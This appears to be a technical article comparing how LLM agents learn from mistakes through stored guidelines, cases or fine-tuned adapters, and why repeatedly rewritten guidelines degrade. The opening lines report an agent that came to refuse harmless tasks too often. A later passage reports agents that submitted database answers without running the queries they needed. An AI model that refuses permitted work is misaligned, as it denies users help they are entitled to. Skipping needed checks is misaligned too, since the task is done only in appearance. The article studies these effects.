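Adding lessons from harmful tasks that the agent had refused kept its rate of harmful actions down, but also made it refuse too often, so it completed fewer harmless tasks. This side effect would be easy to miss in the usual checks on new guidelines, which measure only whether the agent solves more ordinary tasks.

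## What happens when guidelines are rewritten again and again?

In many systems, a language model rewrites the stored guidelines after every task or every few tasks, merging them with the latest lessons. This process, called consolidation, keeps the set of guidelines small. It should also make a lesson more general as more cases support it.

But each rewrite can lose a detail. Suppose the stored guidelines include the rule about gift cards from the lamp refund, and each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping the words "gift card". The words then have a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites and a 2% chance of surviving 400. The 99% is invented, and the calculation assumes that a lost detail never returns, which is realistic only if the system has thrown away the original case.

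### A stream of puzzles

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) measures this kind of loss with grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change. The hidden rule selects certain objects, such as the largest ones or those inside a frame, and changes them, for example by recolouring or mirroring them. The researchers generate the puzzles from six ways of selecting objects, which they call families, and seven kinds of change. They therefore know each puzzle's family and correct program, and can check whether a guideline mixes up puzzles with different rules.

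The agent has one store for cases, meaning puzzles with their solutions, and another for guidelines. It can take three actions:

- Retain: save a case as it is.
- Delete: remove an entry.
- Consolidate: turn saved cases into guidelines.

In the forced condition, the model must consolidate at every update, and no cases carry over to the next one. In the automatic condition, the model chooses among retaining, deleting and consolidating. A third condition allows it only to retain and delete.

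The researchers also vary how often the model updates its guidelines. In the one-pass condition, the model receives all the cases together and writes its guidelines in a single update. In the streaming condition, it receives the same cases one or a few at a time and updates its guidelines after each batch. Any difference between the two conditions must therefore come from the updating.

### Failing puzzles it had already solved

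One test used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model went through them ten times, saw the correct program each time, and updated its guidelines after every puzzle. With those guidelines, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results show it is the success rate.) With guidelines from a single pass, the model still solved at least 18 of the 19.

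The fall from 100% overstates the harm because the researchers picked puzzles that the model had solved, and a model doesn't solve the same puzzles every time. When they repeated the experiment ten times, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass guidelines and 55.8% with streamed ones. This 14-point gap is a better measure of the harm from streaming, and it is too large to be due to chance.

They also tested the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory:

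| Memory | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Guidelines after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Guidelines after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The first row looks a little too good because the researchers used those same runs to choose the puzzles. That selection can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first and tenth rounds, since the model had guidelines in both.

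In the first round, average accuracy barely changed, but the model now failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs. It must have averaged about 83% on the other 22. So the guidelines made the model much more reliable on some puzzles and stopped it from solving others at all, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average.

Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of 50 new puzzles from the same six families. When it had to consolidate its experience into guidelines after every puzzle, it solved 51.8% of them after learning from 100 puzzles, but only 43.2% after 400, losing most of the initial gain.

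### Agents that manage their own memory

A better agent might avoid this by editing its memory more carefully. The researchers therefore gave OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, full freedom to inspect, revise and delete its own notes. They ran it with four models at their highest reasoning settings. Accuracy on 50 puzzles, in per cent, was:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
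|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

All four improved and then declined, although Claude Sonnet 5 still finished above its starting point. GPT-5.5's improvement was a single puzzle.

Comparing a final score with the best earlier one exaggerates any decline, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose a memory's quality never changes, but its measured score varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. Over six measurements, the last score will average about 5 points below the best. The declines of 10 to 22 points in the table are larger than that. But the researchers use the same comparison to argue that seven published memory systems all get worse in at least one setting, and some of those smaller declines could easily be noise.

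Prompt length doesn't explain the result, because padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. An automatic method for improving prompts raised accuracy with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt instructed the model to work out the rule from the puzzle's own examples first and to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint.

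### How the guidelines go wrong

The researchers describe three ways in which consolidation damages guidelines. The first is wrong grouping, where the model combines cases that don't belong together. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles, which came from all six families, one store contained a single guideline, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. GPT-5.4 then attempted a puzzle whose rule was to erase every object of one colour. Its program was right on all ten test grids without memory, but with the guideline it looked for a frame, produced an empty grid and got all ten wrong.

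The model can distinguish the families given enough puzzles. In the automatic condition, it took 568 puzzles to build a store of cases that covered all six families, whereas forced consolidation makes it commit to a grouping after eight puzzles.

The second kind of damage is the loss of the condition that limits when a guideline applies. For example, GPT-5-nano rewrote a set of guidelines for ALFWorld's household chores 200 times. After 20 rewrites, the guidelines advised using the desk lamp for tasks that involve examining something under a light. After 200 rewrites, 21 of the 38 guidelines contained the instruction to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp", although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involved a lamp. The guidelines had also lost useful information, such as the fact that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

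Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of the 48 tasks with the original guidelines, 22 after the guidelines had been rewritten 200 times, and 19 without memory. Part of the drop from 41 to 22 may be because GPT-5.4 wrote the original guidelines and a weaker model rewrote them.

The third kind is overfitting to a narrow stream of tasks. When all the puzzles came from one family, the model kept solving exact repeats but failed simple variations. A guideline from the household tasks shows what such overfitting can look like, although the tasks there were mixed. Under that guideline, the agent should put a heated mug straight into the cabinet, but heating tasks can also end with the object on a shelf, on a countertop or in the fridge.

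A narrow stream of tasks can also make guidelines too vague. GPT-5-mini rewrote its memory 50 times based on one puzzle, whose rule was to recolour the largest object. The first version included "max size", but by the last version this had become an instruction to find the maximum of some unspecified numeric attribute.

Learning from failures caused another problem. The researchers showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts and their wrong outputs, expecting it to remove bad guidelines. Instead, it invented a rule that none of the puzzles had, about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes, to explain a line of code that kept appearing in the failed programs.

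Rewriting also makes a guideline's record of use unreliable. In one ExpeL run, the top rule had 28 votes when it gave concrete advice about examining one object with another. By the end it had 99 votes, but repeated edits had changed the advice to preferring actions that advance the current subgoal. Votes were tied to the rule's position in the list, so the new text kept the votes given to earlier versions. A discard score would have the same fault if a system let a model rewrite guidelines without resetting their counts.

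### Which part of the update does the damage?

To separate the possible causes, the researchers limited what GPT-5.4 could see and do at each update. It received one puzzle at a time, always with the correct solution. Accuracy on the 50 new puzzles after 400 updates, in per cent, was:

| What the system did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Used no memory | 38.6 |
| Rewrote existing guidelines | 43.2 |
| Only added guidelines, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
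| Added and deleted guidelines, with the old ones in view | 64.0 |
| Only added guidelines, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Kept the cases, with solutions in words | 70.4 |
| Kept the cases, with solutions as programs | 76.6 |

Forbidding rewrites added 6.8 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs, and hiding the old guidelines added another 20. These figures don't clearly support the paper's description of rewriting as the most damaging single step. When the model can see an existing guideline, it may treat a new puzzle as another example of it, and such mistakes can build up over 400 updates. Hiding the old guidelines no longer helped when each update used eight puzzles.

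The researchers attribute the remaining gap, from 70.0% to 76.6%, to information lost when the model first turns a case into a guideline. It seems just as likely that the extra six points come from having working programs to copy, since cases with solutions written in words scored 70.4%, almost the same as the separate guidelines.

The three results between 50.0% and 70.0% appear to be from single runs, while the others are averages of ten. The large differences are probably real, but the exact order of the causes is uncertain.

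### Editing entries instead of rewriting everything

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2026), which several of these experiments include, is an example of full rewriting. A model answers a question, judges its answer without seeing the correct one, and then rewrites its notes. It keeps solutions that seem useful, corrects or removes faulty ones, and tries to keep the notes compact.

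Repeatedly rewriting notes works very well when one technique solves every question. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of these puzzles with an ordinary prompt, 19% with the method's instructions but empty notes, and 93% with notes. Early on, it had written a program that tries every combination, and it saved the program in its notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stored such a program and improved only from 12% to 14%. On engineering questions, which draw on many different facts, GPT-4o's score fell from 53.2% to 44.0%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 61.2% to 66.8%.

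Rewriting the notes in full also risks losing nearly everything in one step. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*, and observed it when running Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld's simulated phone apps. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next update cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without notes.

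Their own system, ACE, prevents a single update from replacing the notes:

1. One model attempts a task and marks which stored entries helped or misled it.
2. A second model reads the attempt and extracts lessons.
3. A third turns these lessons into a few short entries.
4. An ordinary program adds the entries to the list. Each has its own number, and a count of how often it helped or did harm.
5. The program removes entries whose embeddings are too similar to others, either after each update or when the list no longer fits in the prompt.

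On AppWorld, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% across four measures of success without notes. When it learned during the test, it averaged 51.9% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 59.5% with ACE. However, the ACE agent had also learned from separate training tasks. Without them it averaged 56.1%, so itemised editing probably accounts for at most about four points of the gap. ACE was also much faster on a financial labelling task, where adapting the notes took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 hours for Dynamic Cheatsheet.

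Itemised entries don't protect against bad feedback. On the same labelling task, accuracy was 70.7% without notes. With correct answers to learn from, it rose to 76.7% with ACE and 74.2% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. Without correct answers, it fell to 67.3% with ACE and 68.3% with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

A list of separate entries makes sudden collapse less likely, but it doesn't always prevent a decline, and the result still depends on the model, the tasks and the feedback. In the puzzle study's tests of other systems, ACE's final score on AppWorld was 50 points below its best with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 points below with Claude Sonnet 5. Yet *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that ACE raised a DeepSeek model's score from 78.4% to 97.8% on ALFWorld and from 66.9% to 91.9% on ScienceWorld.

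### Consolidating less often, or keeping no guidelines

Waiting for more cases before each update reduces the number of rewrites and gives the model a better chance of seeing which cases belong together. With forced consolidation, GPT-5.4 solved 43.2% of the new puzzles when it updated after every puzzle, 47.8% after every 8, and 59.0% after every 32. In the opening calculation, updating after every 32 cases would reduce the number of rewrites from 400 to about 12, and the words "gift card" would have an 88% chance of surviving.

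The model can also decide for itself when to consolidate. In this automatic condition, it quickly filled its store with cases and wrote few guidelines. Almost all the benefit came from the cases, and the agent did about as well when it couldn't consolidate at all. According to the paper's summary, such agents were twice as accurate as those forced to consolidate, but its ten-run averages don't show this. With 32 puzzles per update, for example, the automatic condition scored 55.4% and the forced condition 59.0%. The agent may have seen only its guidelines in those runs, which would explain the difference.

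Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, go further and discard guidelines after each use. They argue that a bad guideline can return even after it is deleted, because an agent that followed it leaves records of its actions, and a model that later reads those records may write the same guideline again. They call this error reproduction.

One system stores only attempts and their outcomes. When a new task arrives, it retrieves similar attempts and either shows them to the agent or has a model write advice from them. The advice can describe actions to imitate, an overall plan or mistakes to avoid, and the system chooses among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks. After the task, it discards the advice but stores the new attempt and its outcome.

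The table shows the effect of storing the advice for later tasks instead of discarding it. The figures are success rates in per cent after ten rounds of learning:

| Model and tasks | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

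The effect on Llama-4-Scout is large. The first Qwen result is less certain, because it depends on how quickly the system discounts old results when it chooses a kind of advice. With three other values of this setting, success on household chores was 87.3% to 90.0%, below the 92.7% with stored advice. The direct evidence that errors are reproduced is also limited to correlations between earlier and later guidelines. Storing advice may do harm for simpler reasons, such as taking up space in the prompt.

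Zeng and colleagues' agent, Hippocam, repeatedly summarises its older work. Each summary links to the messages it replaced, so the agent can open the originals if it needs a missing detail. In tests with the same DeepSeek model, Hippocam tied with ACE on ALFWorld and scored 81.9% on ScienceWorld, ten points below ACE. When the agents applied what they had learned from ALFWorld's household chores to ScienceWorld's science experiments, Hippocam scored 78.9% and ACE scored 62.7%. These comparisons suggest that repeated summarising can work, but Hippocam differs from ACE in too many ways to show how much the links contribute.

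### Errors can spread without any rewriting

A memory store can get worse even if its entries are never rewritten. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that store complete cases. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output tended to resemble the stored output, even when the stored output was wrong. If the agent copies a mistake and the system stores the result, the agent has two bad examples to draw on for the next similar task.

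They compared four rules for adding cases, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. The agents answered questions about health records, planned a car's path and identified attacks on a network. Their success rates, in per cent, were:

| Which cases the system adds | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after the starting set | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Those a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
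| Those that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new on two of the three tasks. To test whether copied errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the correct path in place of each stored output. The gap between this version and the original grew over time when the system stored every case or only those a model approved.

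In another test, the system deleted any case whose average result was poor after the agent had used it often enough, a rule similar to Guideline Learning's discard score. When the system judged results against correct answers, deletion raised accuracy to 42.7% on health records and 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model was the judge, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, probably because it removed good cases.

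### One guideline per error, never merged

The worst results above are for systems that keep rewriting the same text. Guideline Learning adds and deletes guidelines but never edits them. In the closest condition in the puzzle study, GPT-5.4 could only add guidelines and couldn't see the old ones. Its accuracy was 72% after 100 updates and 70% after both 200 and 400. Keeping guidelines unedited therefore seems to avoid most of the damage from consolidation.

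The puzzle study only partly matches Guideline Learning. In the puzzle study, the model wrote a guideline for every puzzle, including those it could already solve, and the prompt contained every stored guideline. Guideline Learning writes guidelines only after errors and retrieves at most three. Its guidelines could also be less useful than those in the puzzle study, which came from complete, correct programs.

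Correct labels also interrupt the feedback loop that Xiong and colleagues describe. When an old guideline leads the agent to a wrong answer, the agent still bases the new guideline's conclusion on the label. An agent that judges its own work lacks this protection and could write one bad guideline after another, even if it never merges them.

Never merging guidelines also causes problems. With eight puzzles per update, hiding the old guidelines produced nearly five times as many entries and almost four times as much text, which eventually overflowed the prompt. Retrieving only three guidelines avoids the overflow, but all three could be copies of the same advice. Jayaram and colleagues' results with IBM's guidelines suggest that removing near-duplicates should be fairly safe.

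Guidelines from single errors can also be too narrow, but a system can learn from groups of related errors without repeatedly rewriting its guidelines. If several refund mistakes have the same cause, a model can write a new guideline from the original cases without seeing the earlier guidelines for them. The system can then test the new guideline on other refunds before deleting the earlier ones.

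## How does this compare with training the model on the same mistakes?

Training on a mistake changes the model's weights so that the right output becomes more likely. Supervised fine-tuning does this using inputs paired with correct outputs. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each attempt. One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times, then makes the choices in its better-than-average attempts more likely.

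Changing all of a large model's weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. If $W$ is 5,000 by 5,000, it has 25 million numbers, while a $B$ with 16 columns and an $A$ with 16 rows have 160,000 between them. Unloading the adapter restores the original model exactly.

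### The same reflections in weights and in context

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes using an agent's own reflections. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B and attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, calculations and reading files. After a failure, the model read the record of its attempt, without seeing the right answer, and wrote up to 24 practice instructions with good responses. A program trained an adapter on these, and the agent tried the task again with the adapter loaded. If it failed again, it got one more attempt without the adapter.

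The agent solved 64 tasks on its first attempt and 92 (55.8%) by the end. Putting the reflections in the prompt instead gave a final score 10.3 points lower. But 7 of the 28 recovered tasks came from the last attempt, which ran with no adapter loaded, and leaving them out would narrow the gap to about six points. Trying each task three times without any lessons gave 49.7%, which also beat putting reflections in the prompt.

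More importantly, each adapter came from a failure on one task and then helped the agent retry that same task, much as in Reflexion. The 10.3-point gap is therefore weak evidence about guidelines meant for new inputs.

Kansal and colleagues also tested memories that had to hold the lessons from many failures at once, as a guideline store does. The agent recovered these shares of its initial failures:

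| Memory | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| A separate adapter for each task, then a plain retry | 27.7% |
| One text file of lessons | 18.1% |
| One shared adapter, rank 16 | 16.7% |
| One shared adapter, rank 64 | 14.6% |
| The least similar task's adapter | 9.6% |

Separate adapters clearly beat a shared one. The text file did about as well as the shared adapter, since one percentage point here is about one task. Loading the wrong adapter was worse than a plain retry.

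Some of the tests did use new tasks. Adapters from 28 easier GAIA tasks helped the agent solve 9 tasks it had previously failed, out of a set of 86 harder ones. This raised its accuracy on that set from 40.7% to 51.2%, compared with 43% after a plain second attempt. In another test, the agent received tasks in random order and could reuse adapters from earlier ones. Reused adapters fixed 41 of 282 later failures, or 14.5%. That is not obviously better than luck, because up to two plain retries fixed 22 of 101 GAIA failures in a separate test. Neither transfer test compared the adapters with written lessons.

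The system also loads an adapter only after the agent has failed once, whereas a guideline can be in the prompt from the start. In the refund example, the shop would already have sent the money to the wrong place by the time the adapter loaded.

Storing guidelines in weights may still work better for long tasks. In *No Time Like the Present* (2026), an agent scored 51.4% without help, 49.3% with a summary in its prompt, and 54.3% with the same summary stored in an adapter. In attempts longer than 30 steps, recent observations crowded out the summary in the prompt. Showing a guideline again when the agent needs it might fix this without training.

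### New tasks in a familiar environment

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of transfer. A Qwen3.5-9B agent worked through 109 tasks in four environments. It attempted each new task 16 times, and only these attempts counted towards its score. Afterwards, it could learn from them by keeping records of them in its prompt, by updating an adapter with GRPO, or both. The table shows success rates in per cent. The prompt results are for the method with the highest average, which kept one successful attempt per task until the space ran out.

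| Environment | No learning | GRPO only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes in one code library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Managing files in AppWorld | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| Measurements in ScienceWorld | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Repairing queries for one database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

The other three ways of choosing which attempts to keep also beat GRPO on average. This is good evidence that an agent learns a new environment faster through its prompt than through training when it has only a few dozen tasks to learn from. The two methods did about equally well on the database, which had 44 tasks, twice as many as the other environments. Training might catch up given more tasks. The prompts contained full attempts, so the study doesn't show how well guidelines would have done.

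An agent that used both routes scored only 2.2 points higher than one using the best prompt method, but it worked differently. With past attempts in its prompt, the agent stopped looking up things it already knew, but it also skipped checks it still needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without running any queries. With GRPO training added, the agent ran queries again and still skipped the unnecessary lookups in the other environments. Training may be a good way to correct bad habits that an agent picks up from its past attempts, though Mirtaheri and colleagues don't show that the extra checks caused the higher scores.

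*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on a much longer sequence of 120 professional tasks, each with five levels, and lets them keep notes and skills from one task to the next. All 17 systems had frozen weights, so the main results can't show how memory compares with training. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of levels when it received feedback after a failure and could revise its work once. Across the systems, feedback and revision added a median of 5.3 points. That gain includes second attempts at the same level, and passing a level unlocks later ones, so the gain doesn't measure how much the agents' notes helped with new work.

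### Training a model to use its memory

A model can also learn to make better use of what it retrieves. Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, trained small models on expert runs of easier household and science tasks, then tested them on those kinds of task and on harder kinds left out of the training. In the versions with retrieval, the prompt included two complete past runs. The success rates for Ministral 3-8B, in per cent, were:

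| Method | Household: seen | Household: unseen | Science: seen | Science: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 54.8 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 98.6 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning, with retrieval added later | 97.3 | 67.2 | 54.1 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning on prompts with retrieved runs | 97.3 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 42.2 |

Fine-tuning worked extremely well on familiar household tasks but much less well on new kinds. The comparison on unseen tasks is biased towards retrieval, because the retrieval store contained expert runs of the harder kinds and the training data did not. The result shows that it is useful in practice to be able to add new cases to a store without retraining the model, but not that retrieval gets more out of the same data.

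In the last row, the training prompts included retrieved runs. The model learned to use such runs, and this ability carried over to new kinds of task. All four models that Ferraz and colleagues tested did best with this method on unseen household tasks. On unseen science tasks, three did best with it, while Gemma 3-4B gained nothing.

On the household tasks, Ministral still did well when the store held only five expert runs for each harder kind of task. It even improved on a second attempt when its only memory was its own failed first attempt. On the science tasks, using its own attempts as memory made it worse.

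Similar training might also help agents that make little use of their guidelines, although Ferraz and colleagues tested it only with complete cases.

### Training a small model to write the guidance

SEAM keeps the main model frozen and trains a much smaller one to write advice for it. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. For each problem, the small model writes an analysis, some relevant lessons and a plan, which go into the main model's prompt. During training, it writes several versions for each problem, and the main model attempts the problem with each one. GRPO then makes the more successful kinds of advice more likely. SEAM's lessons are in the small model's weights, so it has no guideline store.

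They trained SEAM on 5,000 mathematics problems and compared it with training the main model directly and with text memories built from the same problems. Averaging their results over four mathematics benchmarks gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.6 | 52.7 |
| Written strategies (Dynamic Cheatsheet) | 65.3 | 56.4 |
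| Retrieved past attempts (Memento) | 66.4 | 58.7 |
| Main model trained with GRPO | 64.8 | 60.2 |
| SEAM | 68.5 | 61.1 |

Written strategies scored about the same as direct training with one model and nearly four points lower with the other. SEAM had the highest average with both models, but its lead over direct training was less than a point with the second. Two of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so small differences are unreliable.

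Training the small model was essential. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 38.0% alone, 37.4% with advice from the untrained small model, and 46.0% with SEAM. SEAM also raised the scores of other main models without retraining, but it helped the distilled Llama model less than a version trained for that model did. Nearly all the evidence is from mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers.

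A person can read SEAM's advice on any one problem, but can't look up everything it has learned or delete a single bad lesson.

### Cost, reversal and interference

A guideline needs only one correction and can take effect on the next request. Training used to need far more data, as the supervised model in Pang and colleagues' study did. Kansal and colleagues need only a single failure, from which the model writes its own practice examples. Making each adapter took about eight minutes on a high-end GPU, most of it spent writing the examples, and each adapter takes up around 85 megabytes. That is fast enough for many uses, but saving a guideline in a text file is faster, and the file is much smaller.

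Queries usually take less time and fewer tokens after training than with text memory. *Route to Remember* (2026) points out that text memory adds search time and extra tokens to every query. In the SEAM study, the distilled Llama model took about 0.8 seconds per problem after direct training and about four seconds with each text memory. Direct training took 104 GPU-hours, or 26 hours on four GPUs. If the timing tests used the same four GPUs, the time saved would make up for the training time after roughly 30,000 problems. A simple guideline lookup takes less time than these memory systems, so it would take more problems to make up the training time. Memory can also save time during a task. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agents finished in fewer steps when they had past attempts in their prompts.

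Guidelines are much easier to inspect and undo, because a person can read one and delete it. A separate adapter is also easy to remove, but nobody can read its weights to check what the model learned. If many lessons share one adapter, removing one lesson means training again without it. Adapters also work only with the model they were made for, while guidelines can be moved to a new model and retested there.

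Lessons can interfere with each other whether they are stored in a prompt or in the model's weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B to tool use, finance and biology in turn. GEPA, a method that keeps improving a single prompt, raised the finance score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. A training method that keeps the model close to its previous answers finished with all three scores at or above where they started. But when the task was to learn facts that had changed, the same training method cut the model's score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA's score on those facts fell less, from 0.32 to 0.26.

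The damage from GEPA resembles how guidelines get worse when a model keeps rewriting them. Storing lessons separately, as guidelines or as adapters, prevents one from overwriting another, but the system then has to find the right one, and adapters don't make this easier. In a test on competition mathematics in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026), three adapters accounted for about 72% of retrievals. In earlier tests, one of them had made no difference, one had helped with a single problem, and one had made results worse.

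### When each route makes sense

Guidelines are the better choice when there are few corrections, when a fix has to work immediately, or when the facts may change. For example, "the order summary leaves out gift cards" belongs in a guideline because the shop could redesign that page next month. Guidelines may also be the only choice for a team that can't change its model's weights.

Training makes more sense for a stable task with many checked examples and enough requests to justify the cost. It may also suit steps that an agent keeps skipping despite reminders, such as opening the payment record before every refund. If the agent will keep meeting new kinds of task, results from Ferraz and colleagues support training it to use retrieved text and continuing to update the store.

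A guideline can also make training possible. GRPO trains the agent using differences in score between its attempts, so if the agent gets every refund with a gift card completely wrong, all its attempts get the same score and the agent learns nothing from them. With the guideline in its prompt, the agent should get some of these refunds right, and GRPO can then reinforce what the agent did in the successful attempts.
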